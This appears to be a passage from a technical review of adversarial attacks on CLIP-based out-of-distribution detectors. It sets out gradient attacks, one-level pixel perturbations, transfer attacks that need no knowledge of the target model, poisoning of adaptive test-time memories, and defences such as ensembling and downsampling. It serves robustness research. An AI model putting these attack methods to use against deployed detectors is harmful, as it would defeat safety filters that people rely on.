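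The resilience to image noise is fully compatible with severe vulnerability to attack. Noise with a standard deviation of 25 levels is plainly visible, yet to first order its typical effect on the score is only 25/310, or 8%, of what a chosen one-level change can do. Blur is not random, but it has no particular reason to line up with the gradient either. To rule out a successful attack on the train, a noise test would have to show that random one-level changes move its score by much less than 0.00002. An AUROC curve cannot resolve differences of that size. (Inkawhich and colleagues include random noise as a control in their attack experiments, which is a more useful way to employ it.)

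AUROC also held up because Lee and colleagues corrupted both groups of images, and AUROC depends only on how the two groups rank against each other. Suppose noise lowers the beagle's score from 0.269 to 0.258 and the train's from 0.254 to 0.251. The order stays the same, and so does AUROC, but the app, with its threshold of 0.26, now rejects the beagle. So a stable AUROC doesn't prove that a detector with a fixed threshold keeps making the same decisions, even under ordinary noise. Whereas the noise affected both groups, an attacker pushes one group's scores towards the other's.

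Lee and colleagues state their finding as a formula in which performance stays about the same when "bounded image noise" is added to a typical image. Read literally, the formula also covers adversarial perturbations, since those are bounded too. But they did not test adversarial attacks, and their experiments support the formula only for the noise and blur they tried.

### Why negative labels do not block the gradient

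NegLabel compares each image with 10,000 extra words, which might seem to make an attack much harder. The extra words enter the score in the same smooth way as the class names, however. If S is the share of the softmax total that goes to the listed classes, its gradient before the correction for length is

∇S = [S(1 − S)/τ](a − b),

where a is the average embedding of the listed classes and b is the average embedding of the negative labels, each weighted by how well the image matches them. The attacker moves the image towards a and away from b. Adding more labels adds more terms to b, which costs a little extra computation and leaves the method of attack unchanged.

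Most of those terms add little to the softmax total. At τ = 0.01, ten thousand words with a similarity of 0.10, the low end of CLIP's usual range, contribute as much as a single word with a similarity of 0.19. The few negative labels that fit the image determine the score, so the attacker has to move the image away from those labels.

Negative labels can still increase how far an attacker has to rotate the image embedding. With "train" as a negative label, the train photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to that word and 0.22 to the best-matching breed. If the threshold is 0.5, the attacker has to close almost the whole gap of 0.08. If the text embeddings are at right angles to one another, this takes a rotation of 3.2 degrees, twice the 1.6 degrees for MCM under the same assumption. The gain is modest and depends on where the developer sets the threshold.

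In the ID→OOD direction, a long list may even help the attacker, who can move the beagle image's embedding towards whichever of the 10,000 words is easiest to reach. NegLabel's grouping limits this. With G groups, a single word can lower the averaged score by at most 1/G, so a large drop requires matches in many groups. Grouping offers no similar protection in the OOD→ID direction, because the listed classes appear in every group and a better match with one of them raises all the group scores.

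### When one image affects later decisions

A detector with fixed texts scores each image separately, so an attack on one photograph changes only the decision for that photograph. If a detector learns from test images, the attack can also affect later decisions. *TTL* (2026) collects images that a base detector classifies as OOD, learns new OOD prompts from them and stores the results in a bank for later batches. *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents CoEvo, which updates a cache of texts and a cache of image features as it runs. *Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) keeps CLIP frozen but trains a small linear layer throughout the test to separate ID images from the rest.

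Developers have good reason to want this. With ImageNet as the list, *OODD* (2025) added a dictionary of test-time features to MCM and cut FPR95 from 30.9% to 2.2% on iNaturalist and from 57.8% to 30.7% on Textures. (On Places it made no difference to FPR95 and lowered AUROC by 2.7 points.)

An attacked image could enter the memory under the wrong label. After a successful ID→OOD attack, the beagle's embedding has turned by about three degrees, enough for the text-based score to reject it, but its cosine with the original embedding is still above 0.998. A memory of image features would then store a near-copy of a clean beagle as an OOD example. The detector might reject the next, unaltered photograph of a beagle because it resembles that entry. In the opposite direction, an attacked train stored as an ID image could make later trains easier to accept.

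Experiments on classifiers show that this kind of spread can happen. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied models that update their weights on test images and measured errors on other users' clean images. The attacker in these experiments knows the original model but cannot see its updated weights or anyone else's images. They train a substitute model on the answers to their own queries and use it to compute the perturbations, which worked about as well as having the real weights. Poisoned images did more damage when their features stayed close to those of ordinary images, as the attacked beagle's would. Earlier tests had made existing attacks look stronger than they were by giving the attacker too much information, and the paper's own attack did better than those attacks under realistic limits.

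An OOD detector's memory can also fill with mislabeled images without an attacker. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) ran adaptive detectors on stored features from several kinds of encoder, including CLIP, in 96 combinations of encoder and data. These detectors compare images with stored images and do not use class names. When OOD images made up at most 10% of the total and arrived in bursts, a detector with an OOD dictionary lost an average of 16.3 points of AUROC compared with the same detector without updates. More than 90% of the entries in that dictionary were ID images. In a repeat with new random seeds, the loss was 11.4 points.

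Balachandran traces the errors to two causes. First, the detector adds a fixed share of every batch to its dictionary, so it must add ID images when a batch contains no OOD images. This accounted for nearly all the errors when 1% of the images were OOD. Second, wrong entries lead to more wrong additions because they make similar ID images look more like OOD images. This feedback dominated when half the images were OOD, with each rise of 10 percentage points in the share of wrong entries raising the share of wrong additions by about 9 points. The feedback is how an attacker's image could have lasting effects.

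Balachandran also simulated an attacker by moving the feature vectors of OOD images towards the nearest ID image. A gate that admits new entries only after comparing them with a fixed reserve of ID images kept the dictionary clean throughout. However, the share of OOD images that the gated detector caught still fell from 61.5% to 4.1% when the vectors moved halfway to the nearest ID image. The ungated dictionary was already 91% wrong before the attack, so the simulation could not show how much harm an attacker would add. The simulation also edited the features directly, whereas a real attacker can change them only by altering pixels. There appears to be no published test in which an attacker alters pixels to corrupt the memory of a CLIP-based OOD detector.

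## How far do the scores fall under a change of one pixel level?

In January 2022, Fort tested whether changing each pixel value by one level could fool a real detector, a question the linear argument leaves open. This appears to be the first attack on a CLIP-based OOD score. AUROC fell from 94.68% to below 10%, so an attacked out-of-distribution image scored higher than an unaltered in-distribution one in more than nine out of ten pairs.

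### The experiment

The task was near-OOD detection, with CIFAR-100 classes as the in-distribution classes and CIFAR-10 images as the out-of-distribution images. Fort attacked 128 CIFAR-10 test images and left the CIFAR-100 images unchanged, so the AUROC figures measure only the effect of OOD→ID attacks. Each attack took 30 gradient-sign steps on the detector's own score. Each step changed a pixel value by 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a thirteenth of a level, so 30 steps could change it by at most 2.3 levels.

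Fort recorded each image's score and largest pixel change during the attack instead of fixing a budget in advance. Linear interpolation between these points gave each image's score at a largest change of 1/255. Fort then computed the AUROC under attack by comparing the 128 resulting scores with those of the CIFAR-100 test images.

Besides CLIP, the experiment tested three detectors built on ViT-L/16, a large image network pretrained on labelled photographs and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. These networks were the strongest near-OOD detectors at the time. Seven months earlier, Fort and colleagues had used them to raise the best AUROC on this task from about 85% to 96%.

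One of the three detectors used MSP. Another used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's embedding lies from the centre of the nearest listed class, relative to how widely the embeddings of a class spread in each direction. The third used the relative Mahalanobis distance, introduced in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021), which subtracts the image's distance to the centre of all the listed classes' images from its distance to the nearest class. Both distances require labelled images of the listed classes, so the two detectors that use them are not zero-shot.

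| Detector | Network | AUROC, clean | AUROC, attacked | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-words minus out-words | CLIP | 94.68% | below 10% | more than 84 |
| MSP | ViT-L/16 | 94.28% | 27.48% | 66.80 |
| Mahalanobis | ViT-L/16 | 97.98% | 41.33% | 56.65 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | ViT-L/16 | 97.11% | 71.84% | 25.27 |

Performance on clean images poorly predicted performance under attack. CLIP and MSP scored within half a point of each other before the attack and at least 17 points apart after it. The plain Mahalanobis distance was the best detector on clean images but did worse than random guessing under attack.

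An attack lowered the Mahalanobis distance of one airplane image from about 2,800, which is typical of the foreign images, to about 600. Listed images typically have a distance of about 1,000, so by this score the attacked airplane fit the listed classes better than most listed images did. In the ID→OOD direction, an attack raised the distance of a crab image from about 1,000 to 2,800, but Fort gives no AUROC for attacks in that direction.

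### The CLIP detector already had out-words

The out-words in this test were unusually good because they were the exact names of the ten foreign classes. They raised AUROC by about 25 points on clean images, but under attack the detector that used them did worse than any of the others.

This is the nearest direct evidence on negative labels, and it is consistent with the gradient argument that extra words do not block an attack. NegLabel might fare differently, because it uses 10,000 words instead of ten and averages its score over groups. Fort also did not attack CLIP with the in-words alone, so we know that the out-words did not prevent the attack, but not whether they made it harder or easier.

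### Why the relative distance holds up better

Fort offers no mechanism for the relative distance's advantage beyond its known stability, but the formulas suggest one. Write z for the image's embedding, μₖ for the mean embedding of class k, and Σ for the covariance within classes. The Mahalanobis distance to class k is

MDₖ(z) = (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ),

and the detector uses the smallest of these over all classes. The relative version subtracts

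MD₀(z) = (z − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀),

where μ₀ and Σ₀ are the mean and covariance of all the listed images together.

The overall covariance Σ₀ equals Σ plus the covariance of the class means. One hundred class means can differ in at most 99 directions. If we rescale the space so that classes have the same spread in every direction, the two distances have identical terms for all the remaining directions, and these cancel in the subtraction. ViT-L/16 embeddings have 1,024 dimensions, so an attacker can change the plain distance along any of 1,024 directions but the relative distance along at most 99.

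This is probably only part of the explanation, since 99 directions are still plenty for an attack to exploit. It does fit the far-OOD results below, where the relative distance does slightly worse on clean images. The cancelled directions can contain useful information about images that look unlike anything on the list.

The relative distance's score of 71.84% does not mean that the problem is solved. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) presents the relative distance as a robust detector based on this experiment. Its summary table lists the 71.84% near the 69.30% of ATD, a detector trained to resist attacks. But the attack on the relative distance changed only the foreign images, by one level, while the attack on ATD changed both groups of images by up to eight levels.

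Azizmalayeri and colleagues, who developed ATD, had put the relative distance through the harder test. They used 10-step PGD with a budget of 8/255 and averaged over eight foreign collections, including digits, scenes, birds and flowers. For an ordinary Vision Transformer with CIFAR-100 as the list, AUROC was:

| Score | Clean | ID images attacked | OOD images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
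| MSP | 87.9% | 26.9% | 12.9% | 0.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 95.1% | 5.3% | 27.9% | 0.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 91.5% | 36.5% | 36.1% | 3.7% |

The relative distance still scores higher than the plain distance, but well below guessing. Its lead is much larger when the attacker changes ID images (36.5% against 5.3%), which the 2022 experiment did not measure. That also fits the cancellation argument, because if the detector uses the plain distance, an attacker can push a listed image away from its class along any of the embedding's dimensions. However, with CIFAR-10 as the list and OOD images attacked, the plain distance scored higher (49.5% against 44.6%).

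*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) studies a different kind of attack, which makes large, visible changes to an image but leaves the classifier's correct label in place. A Mahalanobis detector flagged all such images, but an attacker who took the detector into account evaded it without making the attack less successful. Although the images and budgets have little in common with the one-level test, the plain distance again failed once an attack targeted it.

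Fort tried the relative distance only on the fine-tuned networks, so it is unknown whether it would protect CLIP. It does work well with CLIP on natural images. In *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), the larger CLIP ViT-G/14 scored 96.3% with the relative distance and 73.1% with the plain distance on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

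### Averaging two detectors

Fort also combined two fine-tuned networks, ViT-L/16 and a hybrid called R50+ViT-L/32, by averaging their OOD scores. The attacker knew about the averaging and computed the gradient of the average score. In this test, both networks took images of 224 by 224 pixels instead of 384 by 384, so the results for ViT-L/16 alone are not directly comparable with those above.

With the plain Mahalanobis distance, the networks scored 56.14% and 54.94% under attack on their own and 68.67% together. With the relative distance, they scored 69.82% and 68.53% alone and 78.64% together, the best result at full resolution. (The paper prints the fall for this last ensemble as 9.05 points. Its own figures, 97.69% before and 78.64% after, give 19.05.)

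Averaging helps because a single perturbation has to move both scores. The gradient of the average is the average of the two gradients, which partly cancel where they have opposite signs. If the gradients have the same size and are otherwise unrelated, their average is about 71% as long as either one, and the largest shift an attacker can cause shrinks by the same factor, at least for small changes. Averaging four such networks would halve the shift. If the gradients are identical, averaging gives no protection. Real networks probably lie in between, because perturbations computed on one model often work on another.

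The remedy is simple to set up, although it doubles the computation for every image. Even the best ensemble ranked more than one pair in five in the wrong order. Fort recommends both interventions as an easy partial fix and expects safety-critical systems to need stronger measures.

### Giving the attacker fewer pixels

The largest improvement in the paper came from perturbing the original image instead of the enlarged one. CIFAR images are 32 by 32 pixels and ViT-L/16 takes 384 by 384, so Fort had to enlarge them. In the main experiment, the attacker changed the enlarged image, which has 442,368 values. In a separate test on 32 images, the attacker changed the original, which has 3,072 values, before it was enlarged. The gradient passed back through the resizing step, so the attack still targeted the detector's final score.

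At the same one-level limit, AUROC under attack rose from 41.33% at full resolution to 93.11% for the plain Mahalanobis distance, and from 71.84% to 90.13% for the relative distance. The relative distance no longer scored higher, though a three-point difference is too small to take seriously with so few images.

The network has the same weights and the same clean AUROC in both cases, but the available perturbations differ. Enlarging an image blends neighbouring pixels, so any change to the small image becomes a smooth pattern on the large one, with no value more than one level from its original. An attacker who works at full resolution can use all of these smooth patterns and a great many fine-grained ones. The network is just as sensitive to the fine-grained patterns in both cases, but the low-resolution attacker cannot make them.

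A developer could impose this limit by shrinking every incoming image to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarging it again. If the shrinking step averages pixel values, it cannot turn a one-level change into a larger one. CIFAR images lose nothing because they are already that size, so an unchanged clean AUROC on CIFAR is little evidence that detection would hold up on larger images. A photograph of a beagle would lose much of the detail that distinguishes it from other breeds, so the pet app would gain robustness but classify less accurately and probably detect out-of-distribution images less well.

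In the ensemble results, the plain distance with ViT-L/16 scored 56.14% under attack at 224 by 224 pixels and 41.33% at 384 by 384. The relative distance did not benefit from the lower resolution, scoring 69.82% at 224 by 224 and 71.84% at 384 by 384. The effect of resolution may therefore be modest, or absent for some scores, unless the image becomes very small.

Other research supports the general trend for classifiers:

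- *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) contains a proof that, for many standard architectures before training, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, and with it the reach of an FGSM step, grows with the square root of the number of input values.
- In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024), networks that distinguish dogs from churches became more vulnerable as image size rose from 64 to 320 pixels per side. The estimated number of dimensions in which the images really vary hardly changed. Enlarged CIFAR images are an extreme example, since enlargement adds pixel values but no information.

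*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to the CLIP case. The researchers shrank the same photographs to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels per side, and trained a small classifier on top of a frozen CLIP encoder for each size. The encoder always received images resized to 224 by 224 pixels.

They then looked for the smallest change that would make the classifier mislabel 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For images of 30 kinds of food, the root-mean-square change per pixel value fell from 0.51 levels at the smallest image size to 0.20 at the largest. On a harder task, recognising which of ten AI systems had generated a picture, it fell from 0.29 levels to 0.06. These results suggest that the resolution effect applies to CLIP too, but the attacks targeted labels, so they do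 not show what would happen to an OOD score.

### Foreign images that look nothing like the list

The attack also works on obviously foreign images, even though they start further from the listed classes. Fort repeated it with house-number digits from SVHN in place of CIFAR-10, using the fine-tuned ViT-L/16 at full resolution. AUROC fell from 99.40% to 34.47% with the plain Mahalanobis distance and from 97.19% to 43.22% with the relative distance, which lost most of its advantage.

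Both results are worse than on the near task, where the scores under the same attack were 41.33% and 71.84%. Fort calls this weak evidence that far-OOD detection may be more vulnerable. That caution is right for the plain distance, which scored only seven points lower, but the relative distance scored almost 29 points lower. Karunanayake and colleagues, by contrast, say that near-OOD inputs are particularly well suited to these attacks, but these figures do not support that. Near-perfect detection of clean digits gave no protection against digits altered by one pixel level.

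### How much weight the numbers can bear

The sample is small, but the main falls are far too large to be explained by sampling error. AUROC is an average over the OOD images, so if the ID sample is large, its standard error is at most about 4.4 points with 128 OOD images and about 8.8 points with the 32 in the low-resolution test. Sampling error therefore cannot explain the improvement from 41% to 93%, but it might explain small differences between detectors.

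The attack was simple, with one step size and no separate search for the best perturbation within a one-level budget. A stronger attack could only lower the AUROC figures further, so the finding that CLIP collapses would still hold. But the best ensemble's 78.64% is only an upper bound on its AUROC under a stronger attack.

Reading the results off interpolated curves adds little error, since neighbouring points are at most a thirteenth of a level apart. A more important weakness is that the perturbations did not use their whole budget. The first pixel value moved a full level after about 13 steps, and by then any value whose gradient had changed sign had moved less. PGD with a fixed budget would have kept going and used the remaining room. However, the attack also produced fractional pixel values, and saving the images in an ordinary 8-bit file would round these to whole levels and might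 undo some of the effect.

Fort describes CLIP as by far the least robust technique in the study. But the other three detectors used a different network, with different pretraining and further training on labelled CIFAR-100 images, while CLIP had only the class names. Any of these differences could explain the gap. Fort does not name the version of CLIP, but it was probably ViT-B/32, because the clean AUROC matches, to the second decimal, what Fort and colleagues reported for that model. If so, extra pixels would not explain CLIP's larger fall, because ViT-B/32 takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, about a third as many values as ViT-L/16 had at 384 by 384.

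The food classifiers of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues offer a limited check on whether CLIP's fragility comes from comparing images with text, because their CLIP-based classifier also learned from labelled images. At 64 by 64 pixels, it was still easier to fool than three fine-tuned convolutional networks. Fooling it typically took a change of 0.51 levels, compared with 0.86 to 0.94 for the networks. Some of CLIP's fragility therefore seems to come from its image encoder. At 400 by 400, however, one of the three networks, MobileNet, was easier to fool than CLIP, so CLIP is not always the weakest choice.

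## Does the attacker need to know the model or the class list?

An attacker can make CLIP-based detectors reject ordinary photographs of listed classes without knowing the exact model or any class names, at least when each pixel value can change by up to 16 levels. Fort's one-level attack used both to compute the gradient of the target's own score. Inkawhich and colleagues tested an attacker who has to guess the model and never sees the class list. Their attacker needed one class name to cause the opposite error, in which the detector accepts a meaningless image.

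### Guessing the model

In June 2023 the researchers charted downloads of the ten most popular models for zero-shot image classification on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A few had far more downloads than the rest. The two main publishers, OpenAI and the non-profit LAION, both used standard versions of the Vision Transformer (ViT). So if an attacker guesses that the target is a popular model and is wrong, the target is probably still a similar model.

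Downloads are still concentrated. In April 2026, Hugging Face listed 28.8 million downloads for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which was also the most popular model in 2023, and 398,000 for LAION's ViT-H/14. Across all types of models, the top 200, or 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of downloads (Hugging Face, 2026). Download counts are only a rough guide to which models companies run, since one automated test system can download the same model thousands of times.

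Guessing the model correctly helps the attacker less if the developer has fine-tuned it. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) computed perturbations on three public image encoders and tested them on fine-tuned copies. One was DINOv2, a Meta model trained on images without captions. Under attack, a classifier built on the unchanged DINOv2 recognised 0.2% of images from ten ImageNet classes. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights alone, raised this to 10.4%. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, raised it to 92.4%. The other two encoders showed the same pattern.

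Zero-shot users rarely have this protection, because they have no labelled images with which to retrain the encoder.

### Moving an embedding away from its start

The ID→OOD attack is called Away From Start. It looks for the permitted perturbation δ that achieves

min cos(f(x + δ), f(x)),

where f(x) is the image encoder's output for the original image. The attacker turns this output as far as possible from its original direction, in the hope that it will no longer lie near any listed class. No text enters the calculation, so the attack also works on encoders that have no text side. (For CLIP, f is the output before the final step that maps it into the space shared with text.)

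The pet app gives an idea of what the attacker loses by not knowing the class list. An attacker who has the four breed sentences can turn the beagle's embedding directly away from the beagle sentence, and just under three degrees is enough for a rejection. If the embedding instead turns in a direction unrelated to any of the sentences, all four similarities shrink in proportion to the cosine of the angle. For a rejection, the beagle's lead over the other breeds has to fall from 0.10 to 0.053, which takes a turn of 58 degrees. Real embeddings won't turn in a perfectly unrelated direction, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests why an attacker without the list needs a larger budget.

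A perturbation that exploits one model's peculiarities may fail on another. To avoid this, Inkawhich and colleagues used several known techniques, such as randomly resizing the image during the attack and computing the perturbation on more than one model at once.

### The test and its reversed AUROC

The targets were eight CLIP models: three ViTs from OpenAI, three ViTs from LAION, and two LAION models built on ConvNeXt, a convolutional design. Each used MCM as its detector. The researchers tried four class lists: the breeds in Oxford-IIIT Pet, the dishes in Food-101, and selections of 20 and 100 ImageNet classes. They attacked every ID test image with a budget of 16/255 and 20 gradient steps, then tested the attacked images on all eight models. Each black-box figure is an average over the models that the attacker had not used.

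These ID→OOD results use AUROC in an unusual way, to compare clean ID images with attacked ID images. It measures how far the attack has separated the two groups, from 50% for an attack that does nothing to 100% for a perfect one. **A higher AUROC means a stronger attack here**, whereas in Fort's experiment a stronger attack lowered AUROC.

FNR95 is easier to interpret. It is the share of attacked ID images that score below the threshold that 95% of clean ID images pass, so an attack with no effect gives an FNR95 of 5%. The researchers also measured classification accuracy on the attacked images, regardless of whether the detector flagged them as OOD.

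### How often unseen models rejected the attacked images

The table gives the average black-box FNR95, which is the share of attacked photographs that the detectors wrongly rejected.

| Models used to compute the attack | Pets | Food-101 | ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 53.3% | 76.5% | 47.8% | 30.3% |
| LAION ViT-H/14 | 89.8% | 91.3% | 76.8% | 54.5% |
| LAION ViT-H/14 and ViT-B/32 | 96.2% | 97.2% | 87.7% | 66.6% |
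| The same two and DINOv2 | 96.8% | 97.4% | 91.5% | 68.1% |

The choice of source model matters a great deal. OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the most downloaded model, was the weakest single source on all four lists. LAION's ViT-H/14 was the best, or within half a point of the best, on all four. The most popular model is therefore a poor default for an attacker who wants the attack to work even if their guess is wrong.

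Most of the further improvement came from adding the small ViT-B/32. DINOv2 then added between 0.2 and 3.8 points. The table slightly overstates the effect of ViT-B/32, because a model used in the attack no longer counts as an unseen target, and ViT-B/32 had been one of the harder targets. On the six remaining targets, ViT-H/14 alone achieves 91.3% on pets and 56.7% on ImageNet-100, so adding ViT-B/32 gains about 5 and 10 points, rather than the table's 6 and 12.

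ImageNet-100 looks much safer than the pet list, partly because the detector is lenient with the 100-class list. With that list, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 rejected only 49% to 75% of natural out-of-distribution (OOD) images, depending on the collection. The three-model attack made it reject 72.4% of the attacked ID images, a higher rate than for natural OOD images from three of the four collections.

Most attacked images that pass the detector are misclassified. In the three-model attack on ImageNet-100, 31.9% of the images passed and average accuracy was 10.4%, so at least 21.5% of all the images passed with a wrong label.

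#### A wrong guess can work better than a right one

On three of the four class lists, the three-model attack caused more rejections on OpenAI's ViT-L/14 than the same kind of attack computed on ViT-L/14 itself, even though the three-model attacker had never used ViT-L/14. The rejection rates were 72.4% and 62.7% on ImageNet-100, and 97.9% and 87.8% on Food-101.

This is possible because Away From Start does not target the OOD score. Access to the weights lets the attacker turn the embedding further, but the embedding may end up near another listed class, where the score is high again. On LAION's ViT-B/32, for example, attacking pet images with the model's own weights cut accuracy to 1.0%, but the model still accepted 30.7% of the images, nearly all with the wrong breed. An attacker who knew both the weights and the list could attack the score directly and would presumably do better than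 either. Inkawhich and colleagues did not run that comparison.

#### Similar designs share weaknesses

Results for individual pairs suggest that attacks transfer best between encoders of the same design, even those from different publishers. With ImageNet-100 as the class list, perturbations from LAION's ViT-B/32 made OpenAI's ViT-B/32 reject 66.9% of images, but made LAION's own ViT-L/14 reject only 52.9%. Perturbations from OpenAI's ViT-B/32 made LAION's ViT-B/32 reject 57.7% and OpenAI's ViT-L/14 reject 35.2%.

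The attack still worked on models with a different design, though. Perturbations from ViT-H/14 made the two ConvNeXt models reject about 91% of pet images and 54% of ImageNet-100 images, close to the averages for the whole pool.

### Smaller budgets and random noise

Inkawhich and colleagues repeated the pet experiment with smaller budgets, using ViT-H/14 and ViT-B/32 to compute the attack. They tested it on ViT-H/14 itself and on two unseen models, LAION's ViT-L/14 and the larger ConvNeXt. The attack often did as much damage to ViT-H/14 with about half the budget as it did to the other two models at 16/255. At 8/255 it still did severe damage to all three. It damaged the ConvNeXt model least, which the researchers attribute to that model's different design.

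Uniform random noise with the same limit of 16 levels, added as a control, had very little effect on any of the three measures. The damage therefore comes from the choice of direction, as expected from the argument about cancelling pixel changes.

A two-dimensional plot of the ImageNet-20 embeddings gives a rough idea of where the attack begins to work. At 4/255, the attacked images still lay among the clean ones. They formed a separate cluster at 8/255 for the model used in the attack and at 16/255 for an unseen model. Such plots distort distances, so they cannot establish an exact limit, but this one gives no reason to think that an attacker who guesses the model and ignores the class list could repeat Fort's collapse at one level.

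The researchers also used CLIP-Interrogator, a program that searches for a text description matching an image's embedding. After the attack, the program gave a few images an entirely different subject, describing a salamander as a painting of a cat and a train as a bunch of luggage. More often, the description kept the subject but added an odd texture or became vaguer. The program described pizzas as "fractals", a hamburger as a sandwich, and a strawberry cake as a plate of food on a table.

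The vaguer descriptions help explain the rejections. An embedding that means little more than "a plate of food" matches many Food-101 dishes about equally well, and MCM gives a low score when no class matches clearly better than the rest.

### Encoders that learned in other ways

Inkawhich and colleagues found that perturbations computed on CLIP also fooled detectors built on DINOv2 and SWAG, even though the encoders were trained differently. DINOv2 learned from images alone, and SWAG learned by predicting the hashtags attached to photographs. The test was not zero-shot, because the researchers trained a classifier on labelled pet photographs for each encoder and used its highest class probability as the OOD score.

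With logistic regression as the classifier, perturbations from the two CLIP models made the large DINOv2 reject 79.2% of pet images and the large SWAG reject 91.5%. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by the most similar training images, the models rejected 47.8% and 76.7%. So the same embeddings can be easier or harder to attack depending on the score the developer computes from them.

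Using a smaller model from the target's own family did not always work better than using CLIP. A smaller SWAG model caused 83.9% rejection on the large SWAG with logistic regression, less than the two CLIP models together. Against the large DINOv2, a smaller DINOv2 caused 92.7% rejection and the smaller SWAG only 45.9%. The best attack on DINOv2 combined the two CLIP models with the smaller DINOv2 and reached 95.5%. Inkawhich and colleagues suspect that the encoders learned partly similar features despite their different training, but they did not test this.

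Later studies found weaker transfer between model families. Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone is All You Need*, attacked systems that distinguish real photographs from AI-generated ones. Each system consisted of an unchanged public encoder and a small trained classifier. The perturbation budget was 8/255. Perturbations transferred moderately well between CLIP and Swin, another transformer, with about 56% of attacks succeeding. Only 8% to 10% of attacks transferred to DINOv2 succeeded, while perturbations computed on DINOv2 succeeded 31% of the time on CLIP.

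Pulfer and colleagues found that attacks rarely transferred between image encoders, with no clear pattern. Transfer was more likely between different sizes of the same model, but still unreliable. Their objective closely resembles Away From Start, and they note that the earlier Air Force study was unusual in targeting OOD rejection.

The attacks in these studies were weaker than the 2023 attack in several ways, so the results do not simply contradict those of 2023. Musso and colleagues used half the budget and one source model at a time. Pulfer and colleagues limited the typical change to about 2.6 levels per pixel value. Their perturbations also did not survive resizing or flipping, whereas the 2023 attack resized images at random while it ran. The later studies measured wrong labels or other task errors, not rejection by an OOD detector. They do show that the 79.2% for CLIP against DINOv2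 is not a general rate of transfer between encoders.

It is less clear whether DINOv2 is unusually robust. Musso and colleagues had full access to their DINOv2 system, but their attacks succeeded only 62% of the time. They suggest that DINOv2's training makes the gradient less useful to an attacker. But Pulfer and colleagues, with access to a small DINOv2 model, reduced classification accuracy from 96.3% to between 0.1% and 7.9%, depending on which of the model's outputs they disturbed. Robustness in one setting may therefore depend as much on the task as on the encoder.

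#### What a guess at the task adds

Musso and colleagues also measured how much it helps an attacker to know something about the target's task. When the attacker knew that the target used CLIP and pushed the image's CLIP features away from their starting point, 50% of attacks succeeded. The attacker then trained a substitute classifier on real and generated images, without seeing the target's own classifier, and aimed the perturbation at the substitute. All of these attacks succeeded, or 98.5% when the substitute was trained on 100 images of each kind. The success rate fell to 70% when the attacker's training images came from a different source and the target's image processing was also unknown.

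The task has only two answers, so the figures do not carry over directly to a list of 100 classes. Still, the comparison suggests that an attacker who can guess part of the list has a better option than Away From Start. Someone attacking a pet app could list the common breeds and lower the image's similarity to those names. An incomplete list might be enough, since the embeddings of different breed names lie close together.

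### Noise that passes for a listed class

The OOD→ID attack in the 2023 study begins with an image of uniform random noise and turns it into something that the detector accepts. With g as the image's embedding in the space shared with text and t as the embedding of one class sentence, it looks for

max [cos(g(x + δ), t) − λ cos(g(x + δ), g(x))].

The first term moves the embedding towards the class that the attacker has chosen. The second is Away From Start again, with a weight λ of 0.25. Inkawhich and colleagues include it because they found that it helped the result carry over to other models. The attacker needs the name of one listed class, but not the rest of the list or any photographs of that class.

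They used LAION's ViT-H/14 and ViT-B/32 to make 1,000 such images, spread evenly over the possible classes. They then tested the images on ViT-H/14 as the white-box target and OpenAI's ViT-L/14 as the black-box target. AUROC here measures how well the detector separates real ID photographs from the noise images, so a lower value means a stronger attack.

| Target and list | Accepted | Given the chosen class | AUROC |
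|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, pets | 100% | 100% | 0.2% |
| White-box, ImageNet-20 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Black-box, pets | 69.4% | 77.8% | 79.6% |
| Black-box, ImageNet-20 | 82.6% | 94.0% | 71.6% |

In the white-box case, the noise scored higher than almost every real photograph. AUROC stayed well above 50% on the unseen model, where most of the noise images scored below a typical photograph but above the threshold. A stricter threshold would reject more of them, but it would also reject more real pet photographs.

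The same OpenAI model accepted at most 9.6% of natural foreign images from any of the four collections with the pet list, and at most 2.5% with ImageNet-20. The study doesn't report how often the model accepted unaltered noise, so some of the acceptance might not be due to the attack. The labels are better evidence of the attack's effect, because they matched the attacker's choice among 37 breeds 77.8% of the time, and unaltered noise would match it only by chance.

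Inkawhich and colleagues conclude that the unseen model would accept most of the images as the chosen class. This must be true for ImageNet-20, because at least 76.6% of the images have to count toward both percentages. For pets, the guaranteed minimum is only 47.2%, but the real share is probably larger because the images with the highest scores are likely to be those that best match the chosen class.

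A person would recognise these images as noise at a glance, even though some contain faint structures, so they could corrupt an automated count of animals, for example, but would not pass human review. We also learn little from them about how easily an attacker could disguise a real object. A photograph of a train already matches the label "train", and the attacker may have to overcome that match, while noise has no clear subject. The researchers expected the relationship between the starting image and the chosen class to matter, and left natural starting images to later work.

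Neither of the two main experiments on CLIP measured how often a detector unknown to the attacker accepts a natural foreign photograph after a small change. Fort made natural foreign images pass at a budget of one level, but used the target's weights and words. Inkawhich and colleagues worked without most of that knowledge, starting from noise instead of photographs.

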